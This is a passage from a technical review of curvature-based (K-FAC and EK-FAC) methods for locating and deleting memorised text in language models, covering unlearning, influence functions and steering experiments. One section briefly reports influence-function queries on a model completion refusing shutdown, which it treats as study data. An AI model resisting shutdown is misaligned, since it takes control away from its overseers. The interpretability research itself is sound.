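They then computed the Fisher matrix of a single memorised image and removed its nine sharpest directions from the weights. In the network with wrong labels, accuracy on all the mislabelled photographs, scored against their wrong labels, fell only from 100% to 99.8%, so one photograph's directions mattered little to the others. In the other network, accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. The noise images evidently shared some directions, so the assumption that each memorised example has its own directions holds only partly.

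### The effect of layer and reference data

Goodfire concludes that memorised text occupies a common region of the curvature spectrum throughout the model. Experiments by Bernstein and colleagues suggest that this is too general, at least for small image classifiers. In the first layer of the network trained on both photographs and noise images, keeping about 45 of the sharpest eigenvectors gave nearly full accuracy on photographs but under 30% on noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more eigenvectors, so no cut-off preserved one without the other.

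The split also depended on the reference data. In the third-to-last layer of the network with wrong labels, it was clear when Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on correctly labelled photographs only. It was weaker when they used the whole training set, in which one label in ten was wrong. Going by the table above, removing the ten memorised texts from the reference data would lower the curvature of their private directions from 0.05 to zero, which may explain the difference. For language models, this is a reason to screen the reference data for text that shows the behaviour, although nobody has a full list of what a large model has memorised.

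Bernstein and colleagues also use a linear model to show that the flat end can contain useful features. The model learns from informative features and from d noise features with variance 1. An informative feature is distinguishable from noise only if its variance exceeds roughly 1 + √(d/n), where n is the effective number of training examples. With 100 noise features and 400 examples, the threshold is 1.5, so a real feature with a variance of 1.2 can't be distinguished from noise. Increasing the number of examples to 10,000 lowers the threshold to 1.1, which makes the feature detectable. Rare but genuine skills in a language model could be hard to distinguish from noise for the same reason.

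### Arithmetic, facts and logic

Merullo and colleagues extended the band test to four tasks at layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B. In SimpleMath, the model adds or subtracts two-digit numbers, and in TriviaQA it recalls facts. The open-book version of OpenBookQA includes the relevant fact in the prompt. In Boolean Expressions, the model evaluates statements such as "False or not (True) and False". They compared each task with both memorised text and clean text.

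Inputs from the open-book and Boolean tasks activated the sharp and flat bands much as clean text did. They differed from memorised text, which activated the bottom half of the spectrum about 1.6 times as strongly as the open-book questions did. Inputs from the arithmetic and closed-book fact tasks favoured the flat end, so their balance between the two bands was closer to that of memorised text than to that of clean text.

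Recalling a fact might resemble reciting a passage because few texts need any particular fact. It is more surprising that arithmetic might too. Goodfire suggests that the rule a model applies to a sum like 30 + 60 uses parts of the model that also serve memorised sequences. Merullo and colleagues more cautiously note that rarely used directions could equally contain precise mechanisms for calculation. The prompts are another possible cause, because a page of short sums looks unlike most text. Comparing them with number-heavy text that requires no calculation, such as lists of dates, would help to separate the effect of calculation from that of the prompts' unusual form.

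Another experiment by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that the pattern extends beyond fixed strings. They trained a three-block transformer on a limited set of regression problems, each defined by a hidden vector that the model had to infer from examples in its prompt. The model first learned to solve new problems, then lost some of that ability as it memorised the training set. Keeping only the sharp directions in the second block's MLP layer made the model worse on the memorised problems and better on new ones, recovering about half of the lost performance. Doing the same to that block's attention layer made the model worse on both.

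### From activity to responsibility

A high activation ratio shows that a band responds to a behaviour's inputs, but not that the behaviour depends on the band. Another result from Bernstein and colleagues shows that measuring responses can miss such a dependence. They measured how much each image contributes to the curvature along each eigenvector. In the first layer of the network with noise images, photographs dominated the sharp end of the spectrum and noise images the flat end, as expected. In the network with wrong labels, correctly and wrongly labelled photographs contributed in a constant proportion across the whole spectrum, yet keeping only the first layer's sharp directions still affected the two groups differently.

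Deleting a band is a more direct test. When Merullo and colleagues deleted flat components, accuracy fell most on the tasks that the band test had linked to the flat end of the spectrum. This supports the band test, but a successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this for facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, knew. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. Causal tracing then restores the original outputs of a few adjacent MLP layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They also changed the answer for each fact with ROME, which makes a rank-one edit to one layer's down projection.

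Edits did not work better at layers with a large tracing effect, which is evidence against the idea that facts are best edited where they are stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

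These last figures are less decisive than they look, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing facts and strengthening them. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest this happens because information accumulates in the residual stream from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

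Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. In Alpaca-7B, they picked the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a steering vector at these heads worked far better than adding one at random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads did about as well. They then tried editing 24 heads one at a time. At five of them, none of which had stood out in the original search, the edit worked as well as training across all the heads.

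Location seems to matter more when the aim is to remove information permanently. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Editing only the components chosen by tracing their effect on the output often worked no better than training the whole model. For facts about athletes, they also looked for the MLP layers where a simple classifier's accuracy at reading the athlete's sport from the activations rose sharply. Edits restricted to these layers held up better when the questions were made multiple-choice, and the models relearned the old facts more slowly. A likely reason is that output tracing favours components that turn a stored fact into an answer, and editing those leaves the stored fact in place.

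In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in known weights of OLMo models. They scored unlearning methods by how well the size or direction of each weight's change distinguished those weights from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although the model's outputs suggested that it had forgotten the addresses. A simple method that was told which weights to edit scored 0.915, and fewer addresses resurfaced after further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, the best existing method resisted further training equally well. The planted details occupied randomly chosen individual weights, which is probably not how models store information naturally.

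None of these four studies used curvature bands, so they don't refute the band test, but they do suggest a stricter version. To show that a behaviour depends on the flat half of the spectrum, one should also make equally large deletions elsewhere, including at random, and check that they affect the behaviour less. The comparison should be repeated with other wordings of the prompts and after a round of further training.

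### Grouping components into mechanisms

Even a well-supported band locates a behaviour only coarsely. In the 4,096 × 14,336 matrix from the earlier example, the flatter half of the spectrum has about 29 million components, which may contribute to many unrelated behaviours.

Curvature might still reveal which components work together. Mayner tested this in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* using parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a network's weights into rank-one pieces and group the pieces into mechanisms. He kept the pieces fixed and changed only the similarity measure used to group them. The co-activation measure groups pieces that are important on the same inputs, according to a learned importance score. The Fisher measure compares pieces by their output gradients alone, while the K-FAC measure also uses their inputs.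 Mayner had predicted that the Fisher measure would do best.

On 20 small networks with known mechanisms, co-activation recovered the correct groups almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. K-FAC scored 0.25 and Fisher −0.01. K-FAC's score differed greatly between the two decomposition methods. It was 0.80 on the five networks split by one method, which implies only about 0.06 on the fifteen split by the other. K-FAC also separated pairs of pieces that belonged together from pairs that didn't, with a pairwise score of 0.94 where 0.5 is chance, but the grouping step lost much of that information.

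The Fisher measure is weak at separating mechanisms that respond to different inputs but push the output in the same direction, because their output gradients look alike. In constructed cases of this kind, co-activation did much better. On a separate set of 27 artificial decompositions, the ranking reversed: Fisher scored 0.36, K-FAC scored 0.31 and co-activation was at chance. Mayner does not take this as evidence that Fisher is better, because the importance scores used to compute co-activation carried no useful signal there.

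He also compared the measures on a language model with 67 million parameters, where the true mechanisms are unknown. He tested two behaviours, closing brackets and choosing a pronoun that fits its subject, as in "the businesswoman returned to her". Removing the groups found by co-activation lowered the log-probability of the correct token by about 8 nats more than removing the K-FAC groups did. For pronouns, the K-FAC groups on their own restored almost none of the behaviour. They disrupted unrelated text less, but this may be because they contain little of the mechanism behind the behaviour and have less effect overall.

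## Finding a behaviour's weight direction from gradients

The band test sorts weight components by curvature before considering the behaviour. One can instead differentiate a measure of the behaviour with respect to the weights, then use curvature to correct the resulting gradient. This gives one weight direction for each matrix, rather than a band of millions of components.

### The inverse-curvature step

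Let b be a loss that falls as the behaviour gets stronger, such as minus the log-probability of a chosen completion. Its gradient with respect to W is a matrix V of the same shape. Among small weight changes of a given length, a step along −V lowers b the most, but V contains no information about what the step does to other text. A penalty on the change in the model's outputs supplies this. The problem is then to find the Δ that minimises

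⟨V, Δ⟩ + (1/2η) ΔᵀFΔ

Here ⟨V, Δ⟩ is the sum of the entrywise products, which approximates the change in b. The second term is the estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence on the reference data, divided by a number η that sets the step size. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so FΔ = −ηV and

Δ = −ηF⁻¹V

K-FAC replaces F with G ⊗ A, whose inverse is G⁻¹ ⊗ A⁻¹. For one weight matrix the step becomes

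Δ = −ηG⁻¹VA⁻¹

In the two-by-two example, the curvatures are [[4, 1], [0.4, 0.1]]. Suppose that every entry of V is 1, so that all four weights affect the behaviour equally. Leaving out the factor −η, the step is

[[0.25, 1], [2.5, 10]]

and the flattest component accounts for 93% of its squared length. Adding a damping constant of 1 to each curvature before inverting gives about

[[0.20, 0.50], [0.71, 0.91]]

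The table scales each direction so that the predicted divergence is 0.02.

| Direction | Length of the step | Predicted fall in b |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Inverse curvature, damping of 1 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Inverse curvature, no damping | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The undamped step has the best predicted result, but it moves the weights more than three times as far as the plain gradient step and depends mostly on the smallest eigenvalue, which is usually the least reliable. If the flattest component's true curvature were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the undamped step would cause a divergence of about 0.078, nearly four times the prediction, compared with about 0.03 for the damped step.

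The damping constant must be added to the products λᵢμⱼ, not to G and A separately. One rotates V into the eigenbasis of G and A, divides each entry by its curvature plus the constant, and rotates back. With EK-FAC, the re-estimated curvatures Λᵢⱼ replace the products. Adding 1 to the eigenvalues of both G and A instead would give [[0.10, 0.25], [0.18, 0.45]], which reverses the order of the two middle components.

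Once the eigenvectors are available, each new behaviour requires one gradient and a few matrix multiplications. The result also takes little storage. V is a sum of outer products, one per token, so it has low rank when the completion is short. Damping can raise the rank, but Grosse and colleagues found that using rank-32 approximations of the corrected gradients changed their results very little, even in a 52-billion-parameter model.

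### Influence functions

Influence functions use the same inverse to estimate how a model would change if its training set contained one more example. Suppose we add an example z to the training loss with a small weight ε. If the model is at a minimum of the loss, the minimum moves by −εH⁻¹∇L(z), where L(z) is the loss on z. Any smooth measure f of the model then changes by about −ε∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L(z).

Language models are not at a minimum of their training loss, so Grosse and colleagues use a different objective with three terms: the divergence between the model's old and new predictions on the training data, ε times the loss on z, and λ/2 times the squared distance that the weights move. To first order, the weight change that minimises this objective is −ε(F + λI)⁻¹∇L(z).

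This is the damped step from above, with the loss on z in place of b. The inverse-curvature direction for a behaviour is therefore the weight change that influence functions predict if a little text showing the behaviour is added to the training set. A training example's influence on the behaviour is, up to sign, the dot product of its gradient with that direction. Experiments on influence functions are thus indirect evidence about the direction, although they test how well it ranks examples, not the effect of adding it to the weights.

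Grosse and colleagues searched for the training sequences that most influenced an 810-million-parameter model's completions. The top sequences clearly shared words with the query when the researchers used EK-FAC to correct for curvature, but had no noticeable relation to it when they used plain gradients.

Sequences that merely share words with the query are only weakly relevant to it, and larger models' top sequences were more relevant. For the shutdown refusal mentioned earlier, the small model's top sequences contained words like "continue" and "existing" in unrelated contexts. The 52-billion-parameter model's top sequences included a scene with the computer Hal before a spaceship's departure and a story about a man close to death in a desert. But even in large models, a sequence's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query.

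An edit that applies G⁻¹VA⁻¹ to many matrices at once corrects each one separately, so it also ignores interactions between layers. In the deepest digit classifier that Hong and colleagues tested, after 1,000 passes through the data, ignoring these interactions caused only 8% of the total approximation error but 47% of the loss in predictive accuracy.

### Choosing the behaviour's gradient

Curvature cannot make up for a badly chosen V. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the curvature of a behavioural loss with respect to an activation-steering vector depends mainly on the layers after the vector, not on which behaviour the loss measures.

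When the model already gives a token a probability near 1, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the logits, e_y − p, is close to zero. A passage that the model recites with confidence can therefore have almost no gradient. One remedy is to take the gradient of the difference between the log-probabilities of two completions, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. For two single tokens after the same prompt, the p terms cancel and the gradient with respect to the logits is e₊ − e₋, however confident the model is. The subtraction also removes much of what the two completions have in common.

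Sindlinger and colleagues found that this kind of contrast can be essential. In the experiment described earlier, they counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the grammatical pattern being tested. For reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself") and words such as "anymore" that need a negation, they could find the right training sentences only by subtracting the influence on a minimally different, incorrect sentence from the influence on the correct one.

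Even with the contrast, the results were uneven. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the pattern. For reflexives, at most 30% did, while a keyword search got every one right. K-FAC did best of the three gradient methods on all four grammatical patterns, and plain gradients did worst.

Facts were harder, with at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioning both things that a fact connects. With K-FAC on a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of them, such as Paris but not France. Some of this is expected because sentences that mention only one are far more common than those that mention both. A direction computed for a fact about Paris may still be partly a direction for Paris in general, and an edit along it could affect other facts about the city.

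For broad traits, V can be computed from the model's internal activations. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the log-probability with v·a(x), the component of the activations a(x) along a direction v that represents a trait. The gradient of v·a(x) with respect to the weights shows how to change them to increase this component, without tying V to the wording of one answer.

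They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They then removed the most influential examples, retrained the model and had another language model score how "evil" its answers were. Using the trait's direction to choose which examples to remove worked better on all four datasets than using ordinary influence functions. Both methods used EK-FAC and took about the same time, so the improvement came from the choice of V.

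### Directions shared by many training examples

A behaviour rarely comes from one training example. In a 22-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The rest was spread over a very large number of sequences. If many examples push the weights in a similar direction, it might be possible to find that direction without first specifying a behaviour.

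Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, tried this on Gemma-3 4B, a chat model from Google. The model had been through LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, covering tasks from arithmetic to creative writing. The LoRA matrices were attached to the query and value projections of the attention layers, and had 2.2 million trainable parameters in 136 separate matrices. The method has four steps:

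1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each of the 5,000 documents.
2. For each LoRA matrix, keep only the gradient's components along the top 50 EK-FAC eigenvectors, and divide each by the square root of its curvature. This is called whitening. It leaves 6,800 numbers per document.
3. Scale each result to length one and fit a dictionary of 500 directions, or atoms, such that a few atoms add up to approximately the gradient of any one document.
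4. Convert an atom back into a change in the LoRA parameters, and add or subtract a multiple of it.

Whitening multiplies each gradient by F⁻¹ᐟ², the square root of the inverse curvature matrix. After whitening, the dot product of two gradients g and h is gᵀF⁻¹h, the formula for influence, so documents with similar whitened gradients influence each other.

Rosser describes step 4 only as reversing the projection, which could mean either of two very different edits. In the two-by-two example, whitening turns a gradient of all ones into [[0.5, 1], [1.58, 3.16]]. Multiplying this by the square roots of the curvatures gives the plain gradient back, while dividing by them a second time gives the inverse-curvature step, [[0.25, 1], [2.5, 10]].

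Rosser scored each atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its 20 most strongly associated documents. Only five atoms scored above 0.5. They corresponded to short factual questions (0.73), grammar correction (0.67), yes-or-no questions (0.65), simple arithmetic (0.64) and sorting items into categories (0.61). Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the remaining 457 scored below 0.1. The more coherent atoms grouped documents by type of task rather than by topic.

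To test whether the atoms could change behaviour, Rosser picked five and applied each at five strengths in both directions. Each test used 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour. A pattern-matching rule counted how often the behaviour appeared. The table gives the highest and lowest rates over the ten settings.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unedited | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
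| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.20 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Answers starting with yes, no, true or false | 0.65 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Requests for missing input | 0.11 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.10 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists is the best result. The model's use of them increased steadily with the strength of the edit, which is unlikely to occur by chance. The gains of 1 and 5 points are within sampling error for 100 questions, particularly since they come from the best of ten settings.

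The falls to zero are harder to interpret, because a model that has stopped writing sensible text also stops writing lists. The yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent at high strengths. After the edit that removed requests for missing input, the model replied "Okay." to incomplete instructions, which is no more useful than asking for the input. Rosser did not measure general abilities, so we can't tell how much of each fall was specific to the behaviour.

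Rosser compared the atoms with the unedited model, but not with random directions of the same size or with atoms fitted to unwhitened gradients, so the experiment also doesn't show what the method contributes. Rosser varied only the setting that controls how many documents each atom covers. A plain average of the gradients from documents with bulleted lists would also be a useful comparison. If the average worked as well as the atoms, the dictionary would still be a way to discover behaviours, but not a better way to edit them.

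The result is also limited as evidence about MLP edits for two reasons. All the edited weights were in attention layers, where the K-FAC approximation is more disputed. In addition, the experiment kept only 50 eigenvectors per matrix, about one dimension in 330, and so discarded the low-curvature directions that the inverse-curvature step would use most. The experiment therefore shows that gradients can yield usable high-curvature directions, but it did not test low-curvature ones.

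### Weighting the examples behind a steering vector

A corrected gradient can also be useful when the weights aren't changed. *Steering by Influence* describes a way to improve activation steering by emphasising the examples that best represent a concept. Ordinary steering methods count every example equally, including those that express the concept weakly or mix it with something else.

The method begins with prompts that have two possible endings, one with the concept and one without. For each prompt, it takes the gradient of the difference in per-token log-probability between the endings and scales it to length one. It averages these gradients over prompts and multiplies the result by the damped EK-FAC inverse, using curvature statistics computed for the MLP up and down projections on 100 Wikipedia extracts. The dot product of the resulting direction with an example's gradient gives the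 example's score at each layer, and a softmax turns the scores into weights.

Those weights go into two existing steering methods, Act and LinEAS. Both apply a separate linear function to each activation coordinate, which is slightly more flexible than adding a vector. The functions move the activations of one set of texts towards those of another, for example from toxic comments to harmless ones. Act calculates the functions directly, while LinEAS trains them for all layers together.

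The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows the results for reducing toxic text, with general knowledge measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model and method | Toxic outputs, equal weights | Toxic outputs, influence weights | MMLU, equal weights | MMLU, influence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Act | 8.3% | 3.1% | 52.4% | 43.8% |
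| Gemma, LinEAS | 9.5% | 1.8% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama, Act | 25.7% | 17.7% | 51.7% | 27.6% |
| Llama, LinEAS | 10.1% | 5.2% | 55.4% | 55.4% |

Without steering, 34.4% of Gemma's outputs and 26.8% of Llama's were toxic. The weights helped in all four cases, but with Act they also damaged the model, and Llama's MMLU score fell almost to the level of guessing. The LinEAS results are more convincing because MMLU did not change. The gains with LinEAS were smaller on two other sets of prompts, where Gemma's rate fell from 4.1% to 3.4% and from 8.3% to 7.3%.

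Results for other concepts were mixed. In tests of making the models write about everyday things such as balloons or churches, the weights raised Llama's success rate with LinEAS from 29% to 42%, but its MMLU score fell from 50% to 41%. With Act, Llama's success rate fell from 25% to 3%. On TruthfulQA, a test with true and false answers to each question, the weights increased the probability that Gemma with Act assigned to true answers from 0.40 to 0.48, but not the share of questions on which its most probable answer was correct.

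Some of these gains may reflect stronger steering. Giving more weight to the most distinctive examples moves the target further from ordinary text, which would explain why the behaviour and the damage often increased together. *Steering by Influence* leaves to future work the fairer comparison, in which the strength is adjusted until both versions do equal damage. It also does not compare its example weights with ones computed from uncorrected gradients or from activations. The results therefore support choosing examples carefully, but do not show that curvature is needed to choose them.

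### Gradients compared with activations

The band test ignores u, the direction in which a component uvᵀ writes, and doesn't show whether to strengthen or weaken the component. The gradient's entry for that component, uᵀVv, depends on both u and v, and its sign shows which change to make.

This extra information does not always help much when ranking examples. Kowal and colleagues reduce their gradient method to a simple activation score through a series of approximations. They first replace the curvature matrix with the identity, then do the same with the matrix that relates changes at one input to changes at another. After a few more simplifications, the score is just the example's activation along v. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, and the activation score identified harmful training data about as well in many of their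 tests.

The two kinds of score can still disagree about individual examples. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, *Steering by Influence* reports a rank correlation of only 0.32 between influence scores and activation scores, after correcting for noise in both. This shows that they measure different things, but not which one is better. For weight editing, an activation score cannot fully replace an influence score because it doesn't identify which weights to change.

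Gradients describe only small changes around the current weights, so they can miss components that substitute for each other. Suppose that either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour. Weakening one slightly has no effect while the other is intact, so the gradient for both is near zero, even though removing both would stop the behaviour. Dividing by the curvature does not recover the missing signal. Finding such a dependence requires making larger changes to the weights, such as deleting whole groups of components, and measuring what the model can no longer do.

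## Deleting low-curvature components of MLP weights

Merullo and colleagues deleted the low-curvature components of MLP weights to test whether memorised text depends on them. The edit needs only G and A for each matrix, with no further training. It stopped most recitation in OLMo-2, but the model also lost some of its factual knowledge and much of its ability to do arithmetic.

### The procedure

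For one weight matrix W, the edit has five steps:

1. Compute the eigenvectors of G and A and put them in the columns of two matrices, U_G and U_A.
2. Rotate W into the curvature basis: C = U_GᵀWU_A. The entry Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ is the coefficient of the component uᵢvⱼᵀ in W.
3. Rank the components by their K-FAC curvature, λᵢμⱼ.
4. Starting from the sharpest, keep components until their curvatures add up to at least a share ρ of the total. Set the other entries of C to zero.
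5. Rotate back: W_new = U_G C_new U_Aᵀ.

In the two-by-two example, the curvatures are [[4, 1], [0.4, 0.1]], with a total of 5.5. Both rotations are the identity, so C is the same as W. Let

W = [[2, 1], [1, 3]]

and ρ = 0.9. The edit must keep a total curvature of at least 4.95, and the top row has 5, so the whole bottom row goes:

W_new = [[2, 1], [0, 0]]

Deleting a component moves the weights by its full coefficient, so the predicted rise in loss is ½(0.4 × 1² + 0.1 × 3²) = 0.65.

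ρ is a share of the curvature, not of the components. The top-left weight has 73% of the curvature, so with ρ = 0.6 the edit would delete the other three weights. When a few directions account for most of a matrix's curvature, keeping 60% of it can mean deleting most of the components. The edit can also lower the matrix's rank, from two to one in this example, but Merullo and colleagues say their edited language-model matrices kept full rank.

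Curvature describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, but deleting components is a large change. Bernstein and colleagues, who used the same kind of deletion on small networks, found it surprising that a local measure works for such a large change. They suggested that flat directions may stay flat over long distances, but did not test this. The predicted loss is therefore only a rough guide, and the edited model has to be measured directly.

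### Ranking by curvature or by predicted loss

The predicted rise in loss depends on the size of each coefficient, which the ranking leaves out. An older paper, *EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019), accounts for it. To shrink image classifiers, it applies the scoring rule of Optimal Brain Damage in the K-FAC eigenbasis, which gives each component a score of ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². Repeated pruning with this method made a wide ResNet-32 ten times smaller with a negligible loss of accuracy.

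The two rankings can disagree. If only one component is removed in the example, ranking by curvature selects the bottom-right weight, with a predicted loss increase of 0.45, while ranking by predicted loss selects the bottom-left weight, with an increase of 0.2. The second choice is clearly better for compression, but it may be worse for removing memorised text. A large coefficient in a rarely used direction could be what the model learned in order to recite something, and ranking by predicted loss would tend to keep it. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* proposes to compare the two rankings on a language model, using λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² as the alternative to curvature, but has posted no results.

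One could also rank components by their EK-FAC curvatures. In the earlier case where inputs and gradients were dependent on each other, these were [[8, 0], [0, 0.2]]. Deleting the bottom row would then raise the loss by a predicted 0.9 instead of 0.65, while deleting the top-right weight would not raise the predicted loss. No published deletion edit of a language model seems to use EK-FAC.

### Recitation in OLMo-2

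Merullo and colleagues searched for the best settings by trying values of ρ from 60% to 90% and combinations of up to three of the 7-billion-parameter model's 32 MLP layers. The best edit changed the gate and up projections in layers 23, 24 and 25, with ρ = 60%. This was the lowest value they tried, so a lower one may work better.

They measured recitation on two sets of text. The first was a held-out half of the 1,000 memorised sequences described earlier, which come from Dolma, an open training corpus. The second was 512 historical quotes, for which the model had to produce the last eight tokens.

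They compared the edit with two others. BalancedSubnet, from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2025), is a supervised method that learns which individual MLP weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a set of memorised passages but stays low on other text. The other, plain truncation, deletes the smallest singular values from a weight matrix's singular value decomposition (SVD) and requires no data.

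The table shows the share of continuations that each model reproduced exactly. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. It is measured here on ordinary text, and lower is better.

| Model and edit | Dolma | Quotes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
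| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

All three edits nearly eliminated exact recitation of the Dolma text, but their results differed much more on the quotes. After BalancedSubnet, the 7B model still recited 60% of the quotes exactly and 79% at least approximately, compared with 16% and 24% after the K-FAC edit. This is probably because BalancedSubnet fits a mask over individual weights to the other 500 Dolma sequences. The K-FAC edit used those sequences only to choose a few settings, so it was much less able to specialise in them.

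Goodfire's explainer states that both methods had been trained on the Dolma test sequences, which conflicts with the paper's account of a held-out half. The quotes are safer evidence because neither method used them.

The edit raised the 7B model's perplexity by 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84, or about 0.18 in loss per token. The unedited 1B model, which has a seventh of the parameters, has a perplexity of 23.19, so by this measure the edit removed about nine-tenths of the 7B model's advantage over it.

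BalancedSubnet did better on some measures of side effects. It had the lowest perplexity of the three edits at 1B, and at 7B its ranking of the ten most likely next tokens stayed closer to the original model's (0.97 against 0.91, where 1 is identical). But its outputs for memorised prompts were mostly nonsense, often one word repeated, and ordinary prompts sometimes produced nonsense too. When asked for the opposite of "up", it answered "down" and then wrote "measure" over and over. The K-FAC model's text usually stayed coherent.

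Some memorised text survived the K-FAC edit. The edited 7B model could still recite the start of the preamble to the US Constitution. Given the start of the first Harry Potter book, it produced the right street, adding only "London". Changing the position of the prompts also brought back more text, raising the average exact match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the K-FAC edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and expect that further training could bring some back.

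### How much the curvature adds

The SVD results fit the curvature account least well. In the 7B model, K-FAC and SVD differ by about two Dolma sequences and seven quotes, which could easily be chance, and SVD has slightly lower perplexity. In the 1B model, K-FAC leads by 12 percentage points on the quotes, a gap too large to be chance, and has lower perplexity. The clear evidence that curvature improves the edit therefore comes from the smaller model.

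In theory, the advantage could be large. Deleting the smaller singular value of the example's W changes the weights by

[[−1, 0.62], [0.62, −0.38]]

This step is shorter than deleting the bottom row (1.38 against 3.16), but its predicted increase in loss is larger (2.27 against 0.65) because most of the change is to the weight with the highest curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that in trained models the singular vectors may happen to line up with the directions of high and low curvature, which would explain why SVD works so well. They did not test this directly.

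The comparison is also between two tuned procedures rather than two rankings of the same components. The best SVD edit at 7B changed only layer 21, with pruning ratios of 50% for the gate projection and 0.5% for the up and down projections. A clearer test of what curvature contributes would apply both rankings to the same matrices and delete components until both edits reached the same perplexity.

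Merullo and colleagues hope that a better understanding will let researchers choose layers without labels. For now, someone who wants to remove unknown memorised text needs a sample of known memorised text from the same model, and could choose the wrong layers if that sample is too narrow.

### Image classifiers

Merullo and colleagues also edited their image classifier, an 86-million-parameter vision transformer trained on data with 10% random labels. They edited the up and down projections in the first and last of its 12 blocks and kept 75% of the curvature.

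| Edit | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels recovered | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

The two edits removed the wrong labels equally well, but the K-FAC edit preserved more of what the model had learned about the images. It also improved accuracy on new images, though not to the 77.2% reached by a model trained without wrong labels.

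This improvement did not carry over to the language models, whose perplexity rose. The linear model of Bernstein and colleagues helps to explain the difference. Suppose that a model has d noise features, n effective training examples and label noise with a total variance of σ². If the noise features are cleanly separate from the informative ones, deleting them after training reduces the expected squared error on new data by

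σ² × d/(n − d − 1)

With 100 noise features and 400 examples, as in the earlier example, the gain is 0.33σ², but with 10,000 examples it is only 0.01σ². In practice, noise and informative features are not cleanly separated, so deletion also removes some informative ones. When few labels were wrong, Bernstein and colleagues found it best to keep everything. An edit is therefore most likely to improve a model that has memorised many errors from limited data. A language model's memorised passages are mostly correct, and much of what it stores alongside them is useful.

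### Replications

The study by Bernstein and colleagues comes closest to an independent replication. It used exact Fisher matrices, so its results show that the effect is not just an artefact of K-FAC, though only for small networks and some layers. The choice of reference data mattered more when they edited all the layers of an image classifier together than when they edited single layers. With all layers edited, the top of the spectrum separated the true task from the wrong labels only when the reference data excluded those labels.

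No independent replication on a large language model seems to have appeared. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* provides code for one, but the "expected results" on its page come from the original paper. According to its instructions, the paper does not specify which layers to edit in the 1B model, so the project uses layers 11 to 13, scaled down from the 7B model's layers. The instructions also load a first-generation OLMo model instead of OLMo-2. A failure to match the published numbers would therefore be hard to interpret.

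### Losses on other tasks

The edit affects some tasks much more than others, which perplexity does not show. Merullo and colleagues ran the edited 7B model on a wide set of benchmarks and grouped the results by the share of the original accuracy that remained. The model kept 95% to 106% of its accuracy on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions with a source text, 74% to 86% on facts from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. The table shows some of the individual tasks.

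| Task | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet | Share kept by K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% | 106% |
| OpenBookQA, fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% | 101% |
| TriviaQA, source supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% | 95% |
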